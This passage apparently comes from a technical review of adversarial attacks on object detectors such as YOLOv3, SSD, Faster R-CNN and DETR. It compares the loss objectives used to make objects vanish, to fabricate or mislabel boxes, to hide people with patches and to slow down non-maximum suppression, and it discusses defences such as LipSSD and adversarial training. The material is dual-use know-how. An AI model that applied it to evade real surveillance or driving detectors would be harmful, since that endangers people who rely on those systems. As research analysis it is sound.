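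These pushes don't simply add up, because each candidate depends on the pixels in its own way. If all the logits are equally sensitive to the image and their gradients point in unrelated directions, the 10,000 small gradients mostly cancel, and their sum has a length of about 0.1, the same as the real object's gradient. But the push on an empty candidate grows with its objectness, and at an objectness of 0.5 it is 500 times as large as it was at the start, so a few false boxes soon dominate the step once they begin to form.

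Near-duplicates of the real box add to the effect. In the loss as printed, a second candidate on the same object counts as empty. If its objectness is 0.6, fabrication pushes that score up with strength 0.6 while pushing the paired candidate's score down with strength 0.1. YOLOv3's own training rule avoids some of this by ignoring anchors that overlap the object by more than half.

At any given logit, vanishing and the July version of fabrication have gradients of equal size and opposite sign, and both gradients are largest for candidates with high objectness scores. This makes vanishing the better-behaved objective, because it lowers objectness and the high scorers are the candidates it still has to remove. Fabrication raises objectness, so it pushes hardest on candidates that are already false boxes. Average cross-entropy has the same flaw in segmentation attacks.

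### The 2020 results, and what changed in July

Chow and colleagues used a budget of 0.031, a step size of 0.008 and ten steps, starting from the clean image. They report mAP on the full test sets, all PASCAL VOC except for the last row:

| Detector | Clean | Vanishing | Fabrication | Mislabelling, runner-up | Mislabelling, least likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3, Darknet-53 | 83.43 | 0.31 | 1.41 | 4.58 | 1.73 |
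| YOLOv3, MobileNet | 72.51 | 0.58 | 3.37 | 3.75 | 0.45 |
| SSD, 300 pixels | 78.09 | 5.58 | 7.34 | 2.81 | 0.78 |
| SSD, 512 pixels | 79.83 | 9.90 | 8.34 | 2.22 | 0.77 |
| YOLOv3, Darknet-53, on COCO | 54.89 | 0.51 | 5.89 | 7.02 | 0.90 |

None of these detectors had a defence, so the figures are more of historical interest than a guide to current models. They do show that the same method works on two families of detector. Datta and Walter (2025) aim mainly for generality in *Generalized Loss-Function-Based Attacks for Object Detection Models*. They present one algorithm for targeted attacks and another for vanishing attacks, and they say both need minimal adjustment for each model.

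SSD's published loss is zero when the list of target objects is empty, so a vanishing attack can't use it without modification. Vanishing attacks were also noticeably weaker on SSD than on YOLOv3, perhaps because SSD has no objectness score to lower.

A single perturbation for all images did less damage than one computed for each image. Chow and colleagues optimised one over 12,800 training images to make objects vanish, and it reduced mAP to 14.16 on the first YOLOv3 model and 46.17 on the larger SSD. For the MobileNet version, building the perturbation took eight hours, but adding it to an image took about 0.001 seconds, compared with 0.37 seconds to compute a new vanishing attack.

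In July 2020 the same group published *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens*, which uses only selected terms of the training loss for some of its attacks. The vanishing attack lowers the objectness loss computed against an empty list of objects, and the fabrication attack now raises that same loss. The mislabelling attack still uses every term. A separate untargeted attack raises the full loss on the correct output, which is the ground truth in the paper's notation.

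For vanishing on YOLOv3 this was no real change, since the full loss on an empty list already contains nothing but objectness, and the score on the first model hardly moved (0.31 in April and 0.32 in July). Fabrication looks much stronger:

| Detector | April fabrication (full loss) | July fabrication (objectness only) | July untargeted (full loss) |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3, Darknet-53 | 1.41 | 0.25 | 0.56 |
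| YOLOv3, MobileNet | 3.37 | 0.17 | 0.43 |
| SSD, 300 pixels | 7.34 | 0.57 | 0.86 |
| SSD, 512 pixels | 8.34 | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| YOLOv3, Darknet-53, on COCO | 5.89 | 1.46 | 3.52 |

Most of the improvement must come from something other than dropping the class and box terms, such as the reference list or changes to the code. July's untargeted attack keeps those terms and is nearly the same as April's fabrication attack, yet it also leaves much lower scores than April's. Three of the five clean scores also changed between the two papers. Comparing the July attacks with each other is fairer, and there objectness alone does better each time, usually by a fraction of a point.

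The July paper also reports that, at every confidence threshold tested, the vanishing attack reduced the number of detections, the fabrication attack increased it sharply, and the mislabelling attack left it almost unchanged. The untargeted attack was less predictable. In four example images on Faster R-CNN, it filled three with false objects and removed every detection from the fourth.

The paper's success rate for fabrication is lenient, because an image counts as a success if the detector reports even one more object than before. Mislabelling counts as a success only if the detector keeps the object's original box and gives it the chosen label. The least-likely attack met this criterion on under 80% of objects, although nearly all objects lost their correct label.

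TOG's untargeted attack reduced Faster R-CNN's mAP to 2.64, while DAG, the proposal-based attack described earlier, reduced it to 3.56. TOG took 1.68 seconds per image and DAG took 7.99. However, DAG's perturbations were about 29 times smaller in the $\ell_2$ norm, so TOG's lower score doesn't show that its loss is better.

### Objectness, class or box

An attack can also raise one term at a time. Zhang and Wang (2019), in *Towards Adversarially Robust Object Detection*, attacked SSD this way on PASCAL VOC with a budget of 8 grey levels. Raising only the classification loss cut mAP from 72.1 to 1.5, and raising only the box loss cut it to 0.0.

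Zhang and Wang give two reasons why attacking either the class term or the box term is enough to harm the detector. The class and box outputs share most of the network, so a perturbation that corrupts the shared features harms both. Non-maximum suppression (NMS) then combines class scores with box positions, so an error in either can change which boxes survive. In a test with one-step attacks, they measured class accuracy and box overlap before NMS and found that each attack lowered both, which supports the first reason.

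Choi and Tian (2022), in *Adversarial Attack and Defense of YOLO Detectors in Autonomous Driving Scenarios*, reached a very different result with YOLOv4, a successor to YOLOv3 with a separate objectness score. They used KITTI, a driving dataset, with three classes, and a subset of COCO with eight traffic-related classes. The table gives the number of mAP points lost at a budget of 8, from clean scores of 80.10 and 66.10:

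| Loss raised | KITTI, 1 step | KITTI, 10 steps | COCO traffic, 1 step | COCO traffic, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box | 10.44 | 10.66 | 3.30 | 3.24 |
| Class | 9.65 | 9.59 | 3.22 | 3.58 |
| Objectness | 27.31 | 55.83 | 12.45 | 47.08 |
| All three | 22.04 | 55.48 | 12.33 | 46.88 |

Objectness is clearly the strongest single term here. But with ten steps it beats the full loss by less than half a point, so an attacker gains almost nothing by leaving out the other terms. Choi and Tian's example images show many false boxes under the objectness attack, as expected from the earlier calculation.

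The apparent weakness of the other two terms is more doubtful. Ten-step attacks on them did no more damage than one-step attacks, although recomputing the gradient nine more times should normally help. Either these losses rose without affecting mAP, or the attacks weren't optimising them well. A comparison with random noise of the same size would have shown whether the gradients were helping at all, but Choi and Tian don't make one.

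The choice of dataset doesn't explain the weakness either. *LipSSD*, a July 2026 paper on a more robust version of SSD, uses an ordinary SSD trained on KITTI as a baseline. Perturbing images to raise its class loss cut mAP from 79.8 to 22.9, and perturbing them to raise its box loss cut it to 27.5. The perturbations were tiny, with a root mean square change of about 0.14 grey levels.

The detectors differ in ways that probably matter. Attacking SSD's class loss can both hide and create objects because that loss includes the background class, while in YOLOv4 the objectness term controls those effects. This difference can't explain why the box loss worked so well on SSD. The box loss may have worked well because SSD's loss covers every default box that overlaps an object by more than half, so an attack on it also moves the duplicate boxes. If a loss covers fewer candidates, a duplicate it leaves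 out may still give a good box after the attack.

The objectness loss is a sensible first choice for attacking a detector with a separate objectness score, but the evidence comes from one model and two sets of traffic scenes. Zhang and Wang's result can't be used to compare objectness with the other loss terms, because SSD has no objectness term.

### When two terms pull in different directions

Zhang and Wang also compared the gradients of the class and box losses at each pixel. The gradients differed in magnitude and often had inconsistent directions. When they attacked one image many times from random starting points, the images that raised the class loss and those that raised the box loss formed partly overlapping groups.

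A small example shows what this does to an attack. Take three pixel values, with a class-loss gradient of (4, 1, −1) and a box-loss gradient of (−1, 1, 2). Each attack changes every value by one unit, following the sign of its own gradient:

| Gradient followed | Change in class loss | Change in box loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class | +6 | −2 | +4 |
| Box | −4 | +4 | 0 |
| Sum of the two | +4 | +2 | +6 |

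Raising the classification loss along its gradient makes the predicted box more accurate. Following the gradient of the summed loss raises the total most, as it must while the loss is approximately linear. But a detection stops counting as correct if either its class or its box is bad enough, so the attacker needs to raise only one of the two losses. An attack on the sum can leave both errors just short of their thresholds when an attack on one term would have pushed that term's error past its threshold.

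Zhang and Wang used this conflict to design an adversarial training method. For each training image, they make one attacked version from the class loss and another from the box loss, then keep whichever has the higher total loss. Networks trained in four ways gave these scores at a budget of 8:

| Training images attacked through | Clean mAP | Under class-loss attack | Under box-loss attack |
|---|---|---|---|
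| Class loss | 46.7 | 21.8 | 32.2 |
| Box loss | 51.9 | 23.7 | 26.5 |
| Sum of the two | 38.7 | 18.3 | 27.2 |
| Worse of the two | 48.0 | 29.1 | 31.9 |

Training on images made with the summed loss gave the lowest clean score and the weakest resistance to the class-loss attack. Zhang and Wang attribute both results to conflicting gradients. This is plausible, but if the conflict had only made the training images weaker, one would expect the network to keep more of its clean accuracy.

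Choi and Tian extended the method to three loss terms, for class, box and objectness. In their plots, images from the objectness attack lie between separate groups for the class and box attacks, so they suggest that attacking objectness can damage both at once. Such plots reduce hundreds of thousands of pixel values to two dimensions, so distances in them are weak evidence. The training results were mixed. On KITTI, at a budget of 4, training on objectness attacks alone gave an mAP of 49.43 under an objectness attack, compared with 42.26 for training on the worst of the three attacks and 39.65 for training on attacks that used the full loss. On the COCO subset, these methods were within 1.5 points of one another.

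### Assignment during the attack

In YOLOv3 and SSD, the assignment doesn't depend on the pixels, so recomputing it at every step gives the same pairs as long as the reference list stays fixed.

SSD's selection of empty boxes can still change during the attack. With ten matched boxes, the loss includes only 30 of the more than 8,700 empty boxes, so an attack that raises the loss affects only the few empty boxes closest to becoming false detections. Faster R-CNN's proposal stage randomly samples 256 anchors, which makes the gradient noisy unless the attacker keeps the same sample throughout.

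DETR's one-to-one matching has a larger effect. For an attack that raises DETR's loss, the problem becomes

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \sum_{i}\ell\big(y_i,\ \hat y_{\hat\sigma(i)}(x+\delta)\big)\qquad\text{where } \hat\sigma \text{ is the cheapest pairing for } x+\delta$$

Each gradient treats the current pairing as fixed, even though the next step may use another.

Suppose two predictions have almost the same box around a dog. Prediction A gives "dog" a probability of 0.9 and prediction B gives it 0.3, with "no object" taking the rest. An attack changes these to 0.05 and 0.85. The detector still reports one dog in the same place, so the attack has achieved nothing. Counting only the class terms, with DETR's weight of one tenth on "no object", the loss is:

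| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pairing fixed at the start | 0.14 | 3.19 |
| Pairing recomputed | 0.14 | 0.17 |

With a fixed pairing, the loss rises more than twentyfold without any damage to the output. Recomputing the pairing prevents this false success, but it can make the attack alternate between A and B. If A falls to 0.30 while B is at 0.35, the matching pairs the dog with B. The next step then pushes B down with strength 0.65 and A back up with strength only 0.03, because "no object" has a smaller weight in the loss.

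The same weight changes the earlier argument about false boxes. DETR normally makes 100 predictions. If one assigns probability 0.9 to a real object and the other 99 each assign 0.001 to an object, the total gradient on the empty predictions is about 0.01, compared with 0.1 on the real one. Raising DETR's loss therefore acts mainly on the real object at first. False boxes could eventually add more to the loss, because any of the 99 empty predictions could become one.

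If the reference list is empty, every prediction pairs with "no object", so all pairings give the same loss and the gradient never switches because of a change in pairing. If the attack instead aims to mislabel a dog as a cat in the same place, the matching can pair the cat with a different prediction from the one that found the dog. The attack then turns the original prediction into "no object".

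### Attacking detection transformers

Yahn, Tekin and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attention Perturbations for Large Object Detection Transformers*, attacked twelve detectors, including DETR and several of its successors. Their method, AFOG, multiplies a perturbation map $P$ by an "attention" map $A$, value by value, and learns both:

$$x' = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\big(x + A\odot P\big)$$

$A$ starts at 1 everywhere and $P$ starts as random noise. The objective is the sum of a box loss and a class loss, comparing the output on the attacked image with the clean detections. $P$ moves by the sign of its gradient and $A$ by its normalised gradient. (The printed equations add these steps and the printed algorithm subtracts them, so anyone reimplementing AFOG has to work out the sign from the goal.)

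The vanishing version lowers the loss on an empty list of target boxes. The fabrication version, unlike TOG's, has an explicit target. It takes all the predictions on the clean image, including those below the usual confidence threshold, sets their scores to 1 and lowers the loss on that list. The false boxes therefore start from candidates that the detector had already predicted with low confidence.

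With a budget of 0.031 and ten steps, the attacks left these mAP scores on COCO:

| Detector | Clean | General attack | Vanishing | Fabrication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR, ResNet-50 | 42.1 | 4.1 | 4.5 | 9.8 |
| Deformable DETR | 44.5 | 4.8 | 1.5 | 7.1 |
| AlignDETR | 51.4 | 18.1 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| ViTDet | 54.9 | 3.8 | 0.9 | 2.8 |
| Swin-L | 56.8 | 7.3 | 2.4 | 8.6 |
| EVA | 62.1 | 12.2 | 4.1 | 8.7 |
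| DETA | 62.9 | 25.6 | 3.7 | 4.3 |

The vanishing attack beat the general attack on eleven of the twelve models. DETA and AlignDETR would have seemed fairly robust to an evaluator who ran only the general attack, but the vanishing attack, which uses an empty reference list, makes both fail almost completely. This may be partly because an empty list makes the matching between predictions and reference objects irrelevant, but Yahn and colleagues don't test this or discuss the matching.

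Nearly all of AFOG's effect comes from the box and class losses, not the attention map it is named for. Removing the map weakened the attack by 15.1% on average and by 30.6% at most, on InternImage. If that is a relative difference in the remaining mAP, AFOG without attention would reduce InternImage's mAP from 56.9 to about 10.5, instead of to 7.3.

It is also unclear whether the map focuses the perturbation usefully. Under an $\ell_\infty$ budget, every pixel value has its own limit, so perturbing the sky less doesn't allow a boat to be perturbed more. AFOG also changed about 97% of pixels. The map may act mostly as a step size that varies across the image.

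Yahn and colleagues report an 82.7% improvement over the next strongest attack on Swin, but this compares AFOG, which uses the victim's gradients, with an attack built on a different model. The comparison on transformers also leaves out TOG, the most obvious rival. On older detectors, where they do include it, neither attack is consistently better. AFOG left an mAP of 2.28 on YOLOv3 and 0.50 on SSD, against 0.56 and 0.86 for TOG's untargeted attack. (The paper's text gives AFOG 2.62 on YOLOv3, so small differences shouldn't carry much weight.)

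### A detector built to change slowly

*LipSSD* applies several of these objectives to a detector based on the same principle as Massena and colleagues' certified segmentation networks. It rebuilds SSD from layers that can't increase the $\ell_2$ size of a change to their input, except for one pooling layer that can triple it. The convolutions also preserve the size of changes in almost all directions, so that gradients don't fade during training. The part that predicts boxes has no such limit, and the paper doesn't certify the final detections.

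A temperature $\tau$ in the classification loss sets the balance between accuracy and robustness:

$$\mathcal{L}_\tau = \frac{1}{\tau}\,\text{CE}\big(\tau f(x),\,y\big)$$

With two classes and a logit gap of 1, the training push on the correct logit is 0.27 at $\tau=1$ but only 0.00005 at $\tau=10$. A high temperature therefore lets training stop at narrow gaps, which are easier to learn but also easier for an attacker to close.

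The tests use $\ell_2$ budgets. A budget of 3 on a 300 by 300 pixel colour image is a root mean square change of about 1.5 grey levels. PGD had 40 steps, TOG 50 and DAG 100. SLipSSD is a looser version that gives up some robustness for accuracy. These are the mAP scores on PASCAL VOC:

| | SSD | SLipSSD | LipSSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 78.7 | 65.1 | 56.6 |
| Class loss raised | 1.8 | 7.4 | 16.6 |
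| Box loss raised | 2.6 | 16.4 | 33.2 |
| DAG | 0.0 | 7.0 | 25.7 |
| TOG fabrication | 1.9 | 24.1 | 41.4 |
| TOG vanishing | 2.2 | 19.5 | 37.4 |
| TOG mislabelling | 1.2 | 40.0 | 52.0 |

On the ordinary SSD, every objective works about equally well. On LipSSD, the mAP left after the attack ranges from 16.6 to 52.0 depending on the loss. Raising the class loss is the strongest attack. Mislabelling lowers mAP by less than five points, so a test with that attack alone would make LipSSD look almost immune. Mislabelling is harder because it must produce one particular wrong class while most of its other terms keep the detections in place.

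The drop in clean accuracy was much smaller on two narrower tasks. On KITTI, with a budget of 1, LipSSD scored 76.8 on clean images and at least 65.3 under every attack, while SSD scored 79.8 and fell as low as 20.9. On LARD, a dataset for finding runways from the air, LipSSD's clean score was within half a point of SSD's, but the box-loss attack still cut LipSSD's score from 94.8 to 20.3.

*LipSSD* also combines the looser network with Zhang and Wang's adversarial training. At a budget of 5 on PASCAL VOC, the combined model reached 53.7 mAP under mislabelling, compared with 38.4 for an adversarially trained SSD. The paper presents this gain of about 15 points as better robustness to attacks not used in training. The combined model did better on all four of those attacks, but slightly worse on the class and box losses used in training. Under the attack that hurts each model most, the adversarially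 trained SSD did slightly better, with 15.1 under DAG compared with 13.2 for the combined model under the class-loss attack.

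## Detector objectives built from scores, boxes and post-processing

The training loss is poorly suited to attacks that only aim to make an object disappear. It depends on how candidates are paired with reference objects, and it does not include the confidence threshold or NMS. It also rises when boxes are shifted or mislabelled, not only when they are missing. Many attacks therefore minimise a simpler function of the detector's scores and boxes.

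An influential example is the patch that Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé designed to hide people in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras* (2019). According to Cao and colleagues, it introduced losses on objectness, on the class score and on their product, and the best results came from minimising the highest objectness in the image:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\max} = \max_i\, o_i$$

In a YOLO detector, a candidate's confidence can't exceed its objectness, so the detector reports nothing if the highest objectness is below the confidence threshold. The training loss offers no such simple guarantee. Seven of the nine earlier patch attacks in Cao and colleagues' comparison of losses use only objectness, class scores or their product.

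### The maximum and the mean on three boxes

The obvious alternative is to minimise the mean score over all candidates. Suppose three candidates overlap one person, and the detector keeps boxes that score at least 0.5. Each score $s$ comes from a sigmoid, so its derivative with respect to its logit is $s(1-s)$. Minimising four different objectives pushes the logits like this:

| | Box A | Box B | Box C |
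|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| IoU with the person | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Maximum score | −0.090 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean score | −0.030 | −0.053 | −0.070 |
| Sum of scores weighted by IoU | −0.072 | −0.096 | −0.042 |
| Maximum of score times IoU | −0.072 | 0 | 0 |

At first, the gradient of the maximum comes only from box A. Once A's score drops below B's score of 0.8, the whole gradient comes from B, and A's score can rise again. Overlapping boxes depend on many of the same pixels, so lowering A's score will often lower B's too. When it doesn't, the attack can alternate between them.

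The mean acts on all three boxes but pushes hardest on C because a sigmoid is steepest near 0.5, even though the detector would discard C anyway. The mean can also be low while the detector still reports an object. Scores of 0.9, 0 and 0 have a mean of 0.3, yet the detector still reports A. With 10,000 candidates, one at 0.9 and the rest at 0.001, the mean is about 0.001.

Averaging only the boxes that the detector reports avoids this dilution but creates another problem. Lian, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Attack Anything*, average the scores within each detected class and then across the classes:

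$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{obj}} = \frac{1}{N_c}\sum_{j=1}^{N_c}\frac{1}{n_j}\sum_{i=1}^{n_j}s_{j,i}$$

Here $N_c$ is the number of detected classes and $n_j$ is the number of boxes in class $j$. In an image with nine people and one dog, the dog's score has a weight of 1/2 and each person's score has a weight of 1/18.

The loss can also rise when the attack makes progress. Suppose a detector with a score threshold of 0.25 reports two boxes of one class, with scores of 0.9 and 0.3. Their mean score is 0.6. If the attack lowers the second score to 0.2, the detector drops that box and the mean rises to 0.9. This rise doesn't affect an optimiser that follows only the gradient, but one that checks whether the loss has improved, as APGD does, could treat a good step as a failure.

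### Weighting each score by overlap

Zhu, Su and colleagues (2021), in *You Cannot Easily Catch Me*, compared three ways to combine the scores in an otherwise unchanged attack. It tries to hide an object with small patches, and it optimises their shape and position as well as their colours. The preferred loss weights each candidate's class score by its overlap with the object's box $b^*$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IoU}} = \sum_{i\in\mathcal{B}}\text{IoU}(b_i,b^*)\,s_i$$

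The set $\mathcal{B}$ contains only candidates whose score and overlap are high enough to count as detections of the object. A candidate leaves the set once its score or overlap falls below the threshold, much as a misclassified proposal leaves DAG's active set.

The alternatives were to lower only the highest score, or to give every candidate in $\mathcal{B}$ the same weight. An attack succeeded if no box of the correct class overlapped the object and the patches stayed within an area limit. The tests used people from COCO and cars from D²-City, a driving-video dataset, and two detectors, YOLOv3 and Mask R-CNN, an extension of Faster R-CNN:

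| Test | Area limit | Highest score | Equal weights | IoU weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, Mask R-CNN | 10% | 9.55% | 30.81% | 60.93% |
| COCO, YOLOv3 | 6% | 15.40% | 60.24% | 63.75% |
| D²-City, Mask R-CNN | 5% | 11.04% | 59.67% | 62.22% |
| D²-City, YOLOv3 | 3% | 57.11% | 62.13% | 63.50% |

Attacking only the highest score gave the worst result in every test. Zhu and colleagues explain that the highest-scoring box keeps changing, which makes the search for a patch position unstable. Using several candidates clearly helps here, but the evidence for weighting them by IoU is weaker, since IoU weights gained less than four points over equal weights in three of the four tests.

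The success rates also make the one large gain look bigger than it is, because they depend on a single area limit. For Mask R-CNN on COCO, IoU weights nearly doubled the success rate, but the average patch area fell by only a third, from 14.49% to 9.70% of the object.

These results may not apply to attacks with a fixed patch position, where there is no position search to destabilise. Cao and colleagues tested two such patches, both built on YOLOv2. With the 2019 patch, that detector's average mAP on datasets not used to build the patch was 76.33, only slightly below the 81.74 with a random patch. With T-SEA, a later attack that also lowers objectness, it was 20.71. Two attacks with the same kind of loss can differ greatly in strength, so a comparison of complete patch attacks is weak evidence of which loss is better.

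### Multiplying confidence by IoU

Cao and colleagues argue that an attack that uses only a confidence loss can fail to hide a pedestrian. As the attack lowers the score of the best-placed box, a worse-placed box with moderate confidence may survive NMS instead. This can reduce mAP even though the detector still finds the pedestrian.

Lowering IoU alone doesn't work either. In a pilot experiment, it brought the IoU down to about 0.6 but left the confidence high enough for the detector to find the person, even when the attack had only one image to deal with. Their August 2025 loss therefore multiplies the two. For one image it is

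$$\mathcal{L} = \max_{i\in T}\; o_i\,p_i\,\text{IoU}(b_i,b^*)$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of "person", $T$ contains the ten candidates with the highest $o_i p_i$, and $b^*$ is the largest person box in the image. The largest box usually belongs to the nearest person, and hiding one person is enough for success under PASR, their practical success rate.

When a loss multiplies confidence by IoU, its derivative with respect to each one equals the other. With a confidence of 0.9 and an IoU of 0.8, the derivative is 0.8 with respect to confidence and 0.9 with respect to IoU. If the confidence falls to 0.1, so does the derivative with respect to IoU, which is sensible because the box has almost disappeared.

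Several earlier losses used IoU less directly. DePatch used it to help select a box but then lowered only that box's objectness. FDA averaged a combination of class score and IoU over the candidates. An attack on aerial images added the objectness score to the highest IoU. Cao and colleagues argue that this sum doesn't capture the joint effect of the two terms, because the box with the highest IoU may have a low objectness score.

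The ablation (a test that removes or changes one part at a time) compared four losses on YOLOv3: IoU alone, class score times IoU, objectness times IoU, and the product of all three. The product of all three did best on every measure, and IoU alone didn't help the attack. But no version used confidence without IoU, so the ablation isn't evidence that adding IoU improves an ordinary score loss. The IoU-only version was also at a disadvantage because it chose its candidates at random. Most of a detector's candidates are nowhere near the person, so they have zero IoU and provide no gradient.

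T-SEA is the closest to a score-only baseline. Cao and colleagues built patches on each of eight detectors and tested them on all eight. Their attack had a higher PASR than T-SEA in 61 of the 64 combinations. For their attack, they also padded some of the training images to make people smaller relative to the scene, as they are in high-resolution driving footage, so the comparison supports the whole method but doesn't show how much the loss contributed.

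The loss also does not match PASR well. Suppose one box has a confidence of 0.9 and an IoU of 0.2, and another has a confidence of 0.4 and an IoU of 0.6. The loss acts on the second box because its product of confidence and IoU is larger (0.24 versus 0.18). With a confidence threshold of 0.5, however, the detector would report only the first, and under PASR any overlap means the attack has failed. Weighting by IoU fits the ordinary success rate, which requires an IoU of 0.5, better than it fits PASR, the measure it was designed for. In a crowd, the ten most confident candidates could all belong to other people, leaving little or no gradient for the person under attack.

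### Moving or shrinking the box

Zhu and colleagues also tried to push boxes sideways by replacing each class score in their weighted sum with the box's predicted horizontal offset. They counted an attack as successful if no box of the correct class had an IoU of at least 0.5 with the object.

The sideways attack needed larger patches than the vanishing attack on all four detectors. On COCO, its average patch covered 13.85% of the object for Faster R-CNN, compared with 9.36% for the vanishing attack, and 8.31% compared with 5.61% for YOLOv3. The sideways attack should have been easier, because it only had to get below the IoU threshold, which making the object vanish would also do. An attacker with only that goal would have done better to lower the class score. The larger patches are consistent with Cao and colleagues' pilot, where the box was hard to move far enough.

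Lian and colleagues add a term that shrinks boxes. It multiplies each box's confidence by its width plus its height, and its weight in the total loss is 0.01. Leaving aside the averaging, one box contributes

$$s + 0.01\,s\,(w+h)$$

The derivative with respect to the score is $1+0.01(w+h)$. If the coordinates are in pixels, that is 6 for a box of 300 by 200 pixels and 1.5 for one of 30 by 20. The box term therefore acts as a second score loss that gives more weight to large objects. The paper's ablation covers its smoothness term and its way of combining models, so it doesn't show whether shrinking the boxes helps.

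When the attacker can change the whole image, box objectives do better. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024), in *NumbOD*, select the candidates that overlap each object most and pull their corners towards the image's top-left corner. A second term lowers the probability of the correct class and raises that of the background:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cls}} = \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\big(\log p_{i,\text{correct}} - \log p_{i,\text{background}}\big)$$

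With a softmax, this is DAG's logit difference averaged over the candidates, with background as the wrong class for each.

The class term accounts for most of NumbOD's effect. On Faster R-CNN, with a perturbation budget of 8 grey levels, the full attack cut mAP on COCO at an IoU threshold of 0.5 from 50.98 to 0.38. Without the box term, mAP fell to 0.41, and without the class term it fell to 8.67. This comparison favours the class term, which has a weight of 100 in the total loss. The attack was still strong without it, and Zhang and Wang's box-loss attack had already reduced SSD's mAP to zero. Box objectives can clearly do damage when the attack can change every pixel, although the box term adds little to NumbOD.

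### Proposals and internal features

In a two-stage detector, an attacker can also target the proposals. DAG attacks only their classification, whereas R-AP (Li, Tian and colleagues, *Robust Adversarial Perturbation on Deep Proposal-based Models*, 2018) combines a classification loss with a loss on the boxes that the region proposal network predicts. Badly placed proposals leave the second stage with few useful regions to classify.

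Lowering the proposals' objectness may achieve much less. Zhu and colleagues found that it had almost no effect on Faster R-CNN or Mask R-CNN, so they switched to class scores when they tested the 2019 patch on those models. One likely reason is that these detectors pass on the highest-ranked proposals, however low their scores. Lowering every score by the same proportion doesn't change the ranking, so the detector passes on the same proposals.

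R-AP did poorly in Zhou and colleagues' comparison on Faster R-CNN:

| Attack | mAP on COCO | mAP on PASCAL VOC |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.98 | 74.45 |
| R-AP | 11.30 | 47.46 |
| TOG | 8.90 | 5.25 |
| DAG | 3.36 | 5.44 |
| NumbOD | 0.38 | 0.54 |

R-AP had no $\ell_\infty$ budget and distorted the images far more than NumbOD did, so a tight limit doesn't explain its weak result. But TOG's reported squared distortion is 0.02 on COCO and 1.34 on PASCAL VOC under what should be the same budget, which suggests that the baseline settings weren't consistent. The comparison is therefore weak evidence against attacking proposals, especially as it doesn't separate the effect of R-AP's loss from that of its optimiser.

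An attacker can go further back and disrupt the network's internal features. If $\phi(x)$ is the output of some intermediate layer, the simplest objective is

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \|\phi(x+\delta)-\phi(x)\|_2^2$$

This objective requires no boxes, assignment or NMS, so an attacker can apply it to almost any network. However, a large change in the features may not change the detections. Suppose a layer outputs two numbers, 3 and 4, and the rest of the detector uses only the first. Raising the second to 40 greatly increases the objective but leaves every box unchanged. Halmosi and Jelasity's segmentation attack has a more definite goal because it steers the features towards those of a chosen image.

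NumbOD uses the detector's final boxes and class scores. Zhou and colleagues call these "output features", which makes it sound like a feature attack. Two further terms penalise changes to the image's coarse structure and reward changes to its fine detail. They compare the clean and attacked images without using the detector. Removing either term changed the final mAP by at most 0.03 points.

### Defeating non-maximum suppression

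*Daedalus* (2019) attacks NMS by raising the boxes' confidence and reducing the overlap between them, so that many duplicates reach the final output. A simplified objective with the same two aims, for $n$ candidates, is

$$\min_\delta\ \frac1n\sum_i(1-s_i)^2 + \frac{2\lambda}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}\text{IoU}(b_i,b_j)$$

The first term raises the boxes' confidence scores, and the second is their average overlap. The attack needs both terms because post-processing still reduces high-scoring boxes in the same place to one, and well-separated boxes with low scores don't pass the threshold.

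The boxes don't have to move apart, because shrinking them also reduces their overlap. Take two square boxes of side $a$, with centres 10 pixels apart horizontally. Their IoU is $(a-10)/(a+10)$:

| Side of each box | IoU | Result at SSD's NMS threshold of 0.45 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 pixels | 0.82 | one box survives |
| 50 pixels | 0.67 | one box survives |
| 20 pixels | 0.33 | both survive |

Both boxes survive once their sides are shorter than about 26 pixels. An attacker could therefore penalise each box's area instead of comparing every pair, which saves a lot of computation because 1,000 candidates form 499,500 pairs.

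Attacks on speed target NMS because of the number of pairs of boxes it may have to compare. Nguyen and colleagues class these as attacks on availability, which aim to delay the detector's output by flooding NMS with boxes for objects that don't exist. The basic algorithm compares the highest-scoring box with all the others, then the next remaining box with those still left. If all 8,732 of SSD's candidate boxes pass the score threshold and cover the same object, the first round takes 8,731 comparisons and removes every other box. If they all pass but none overlap enough to count as duplicates, NMS makes about 38 million comparisons.

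A latency objective therefore needs many boxes above the threshold and little overlap between them. It has no use for high confidence beyond that point. Pushing a false box from 0.3 to 0.99 adds no comparisons if the threshold is 0.25, so a suitable score term would be

$$\min_\delta\ \sum_i \max(0,\ \tau-s_i)$$

where $\tau$ is slightly above the threshold. Its gradient is zero for boxes that have already passed, which avoids the fault in TOG's fabrication loss of pushing hardest on existing false boxes.

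Low-scoring false boxes may hardly affect mAP, so the evaluator has to measure running time. Neither the loss nor the number of boxes is a good substitute, because software can make many comparisons at once, handle each class separately or limit how many candidates enter NMS. A limit on candidates also limits the slowdown. DETR and similar detectors don't rely on NMS, so these objectives have no NMS step to slow down.

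### Patches as a different constraint

Any of these losses can drive a patch attack. The difference lies in which pixels the attacker may change and by how much. With a mask $M$ that is 1 inside the patch and 0 elsewhere, the attacked image is

$$x' = (1-M)\odot x + M\odot P$$

Each value of the patch $P$ can be anything from 0 to 1, so the attack limits the patch's area but not the size of the change. Lian and colleagues reverse the usual arrangement with a mask that covers the background and leaves the objects untouched.

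A control matters more here than for small perturbations, because covering part of an image does some harm whatever the pattern. When Lian and colleagues replaced the background with random noise, the mAP of YOLOv5x fell from 0.689 to 0.593, and an optimised background lowered it to 0.261. The mAP of Mask R-CNN fell from 0.587 to 0.487 with noise and to 0.396 with the optimised background, so noise alone accounted for about half of that drop.

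If the patch has to work under changes in viewpoint or lighting, the attacker averages the loss over a set of transformations $t$:

$$\min_P\ \mathbb{E}_{t}\big[\mathcal{L}(f(t(x')))\big]$$

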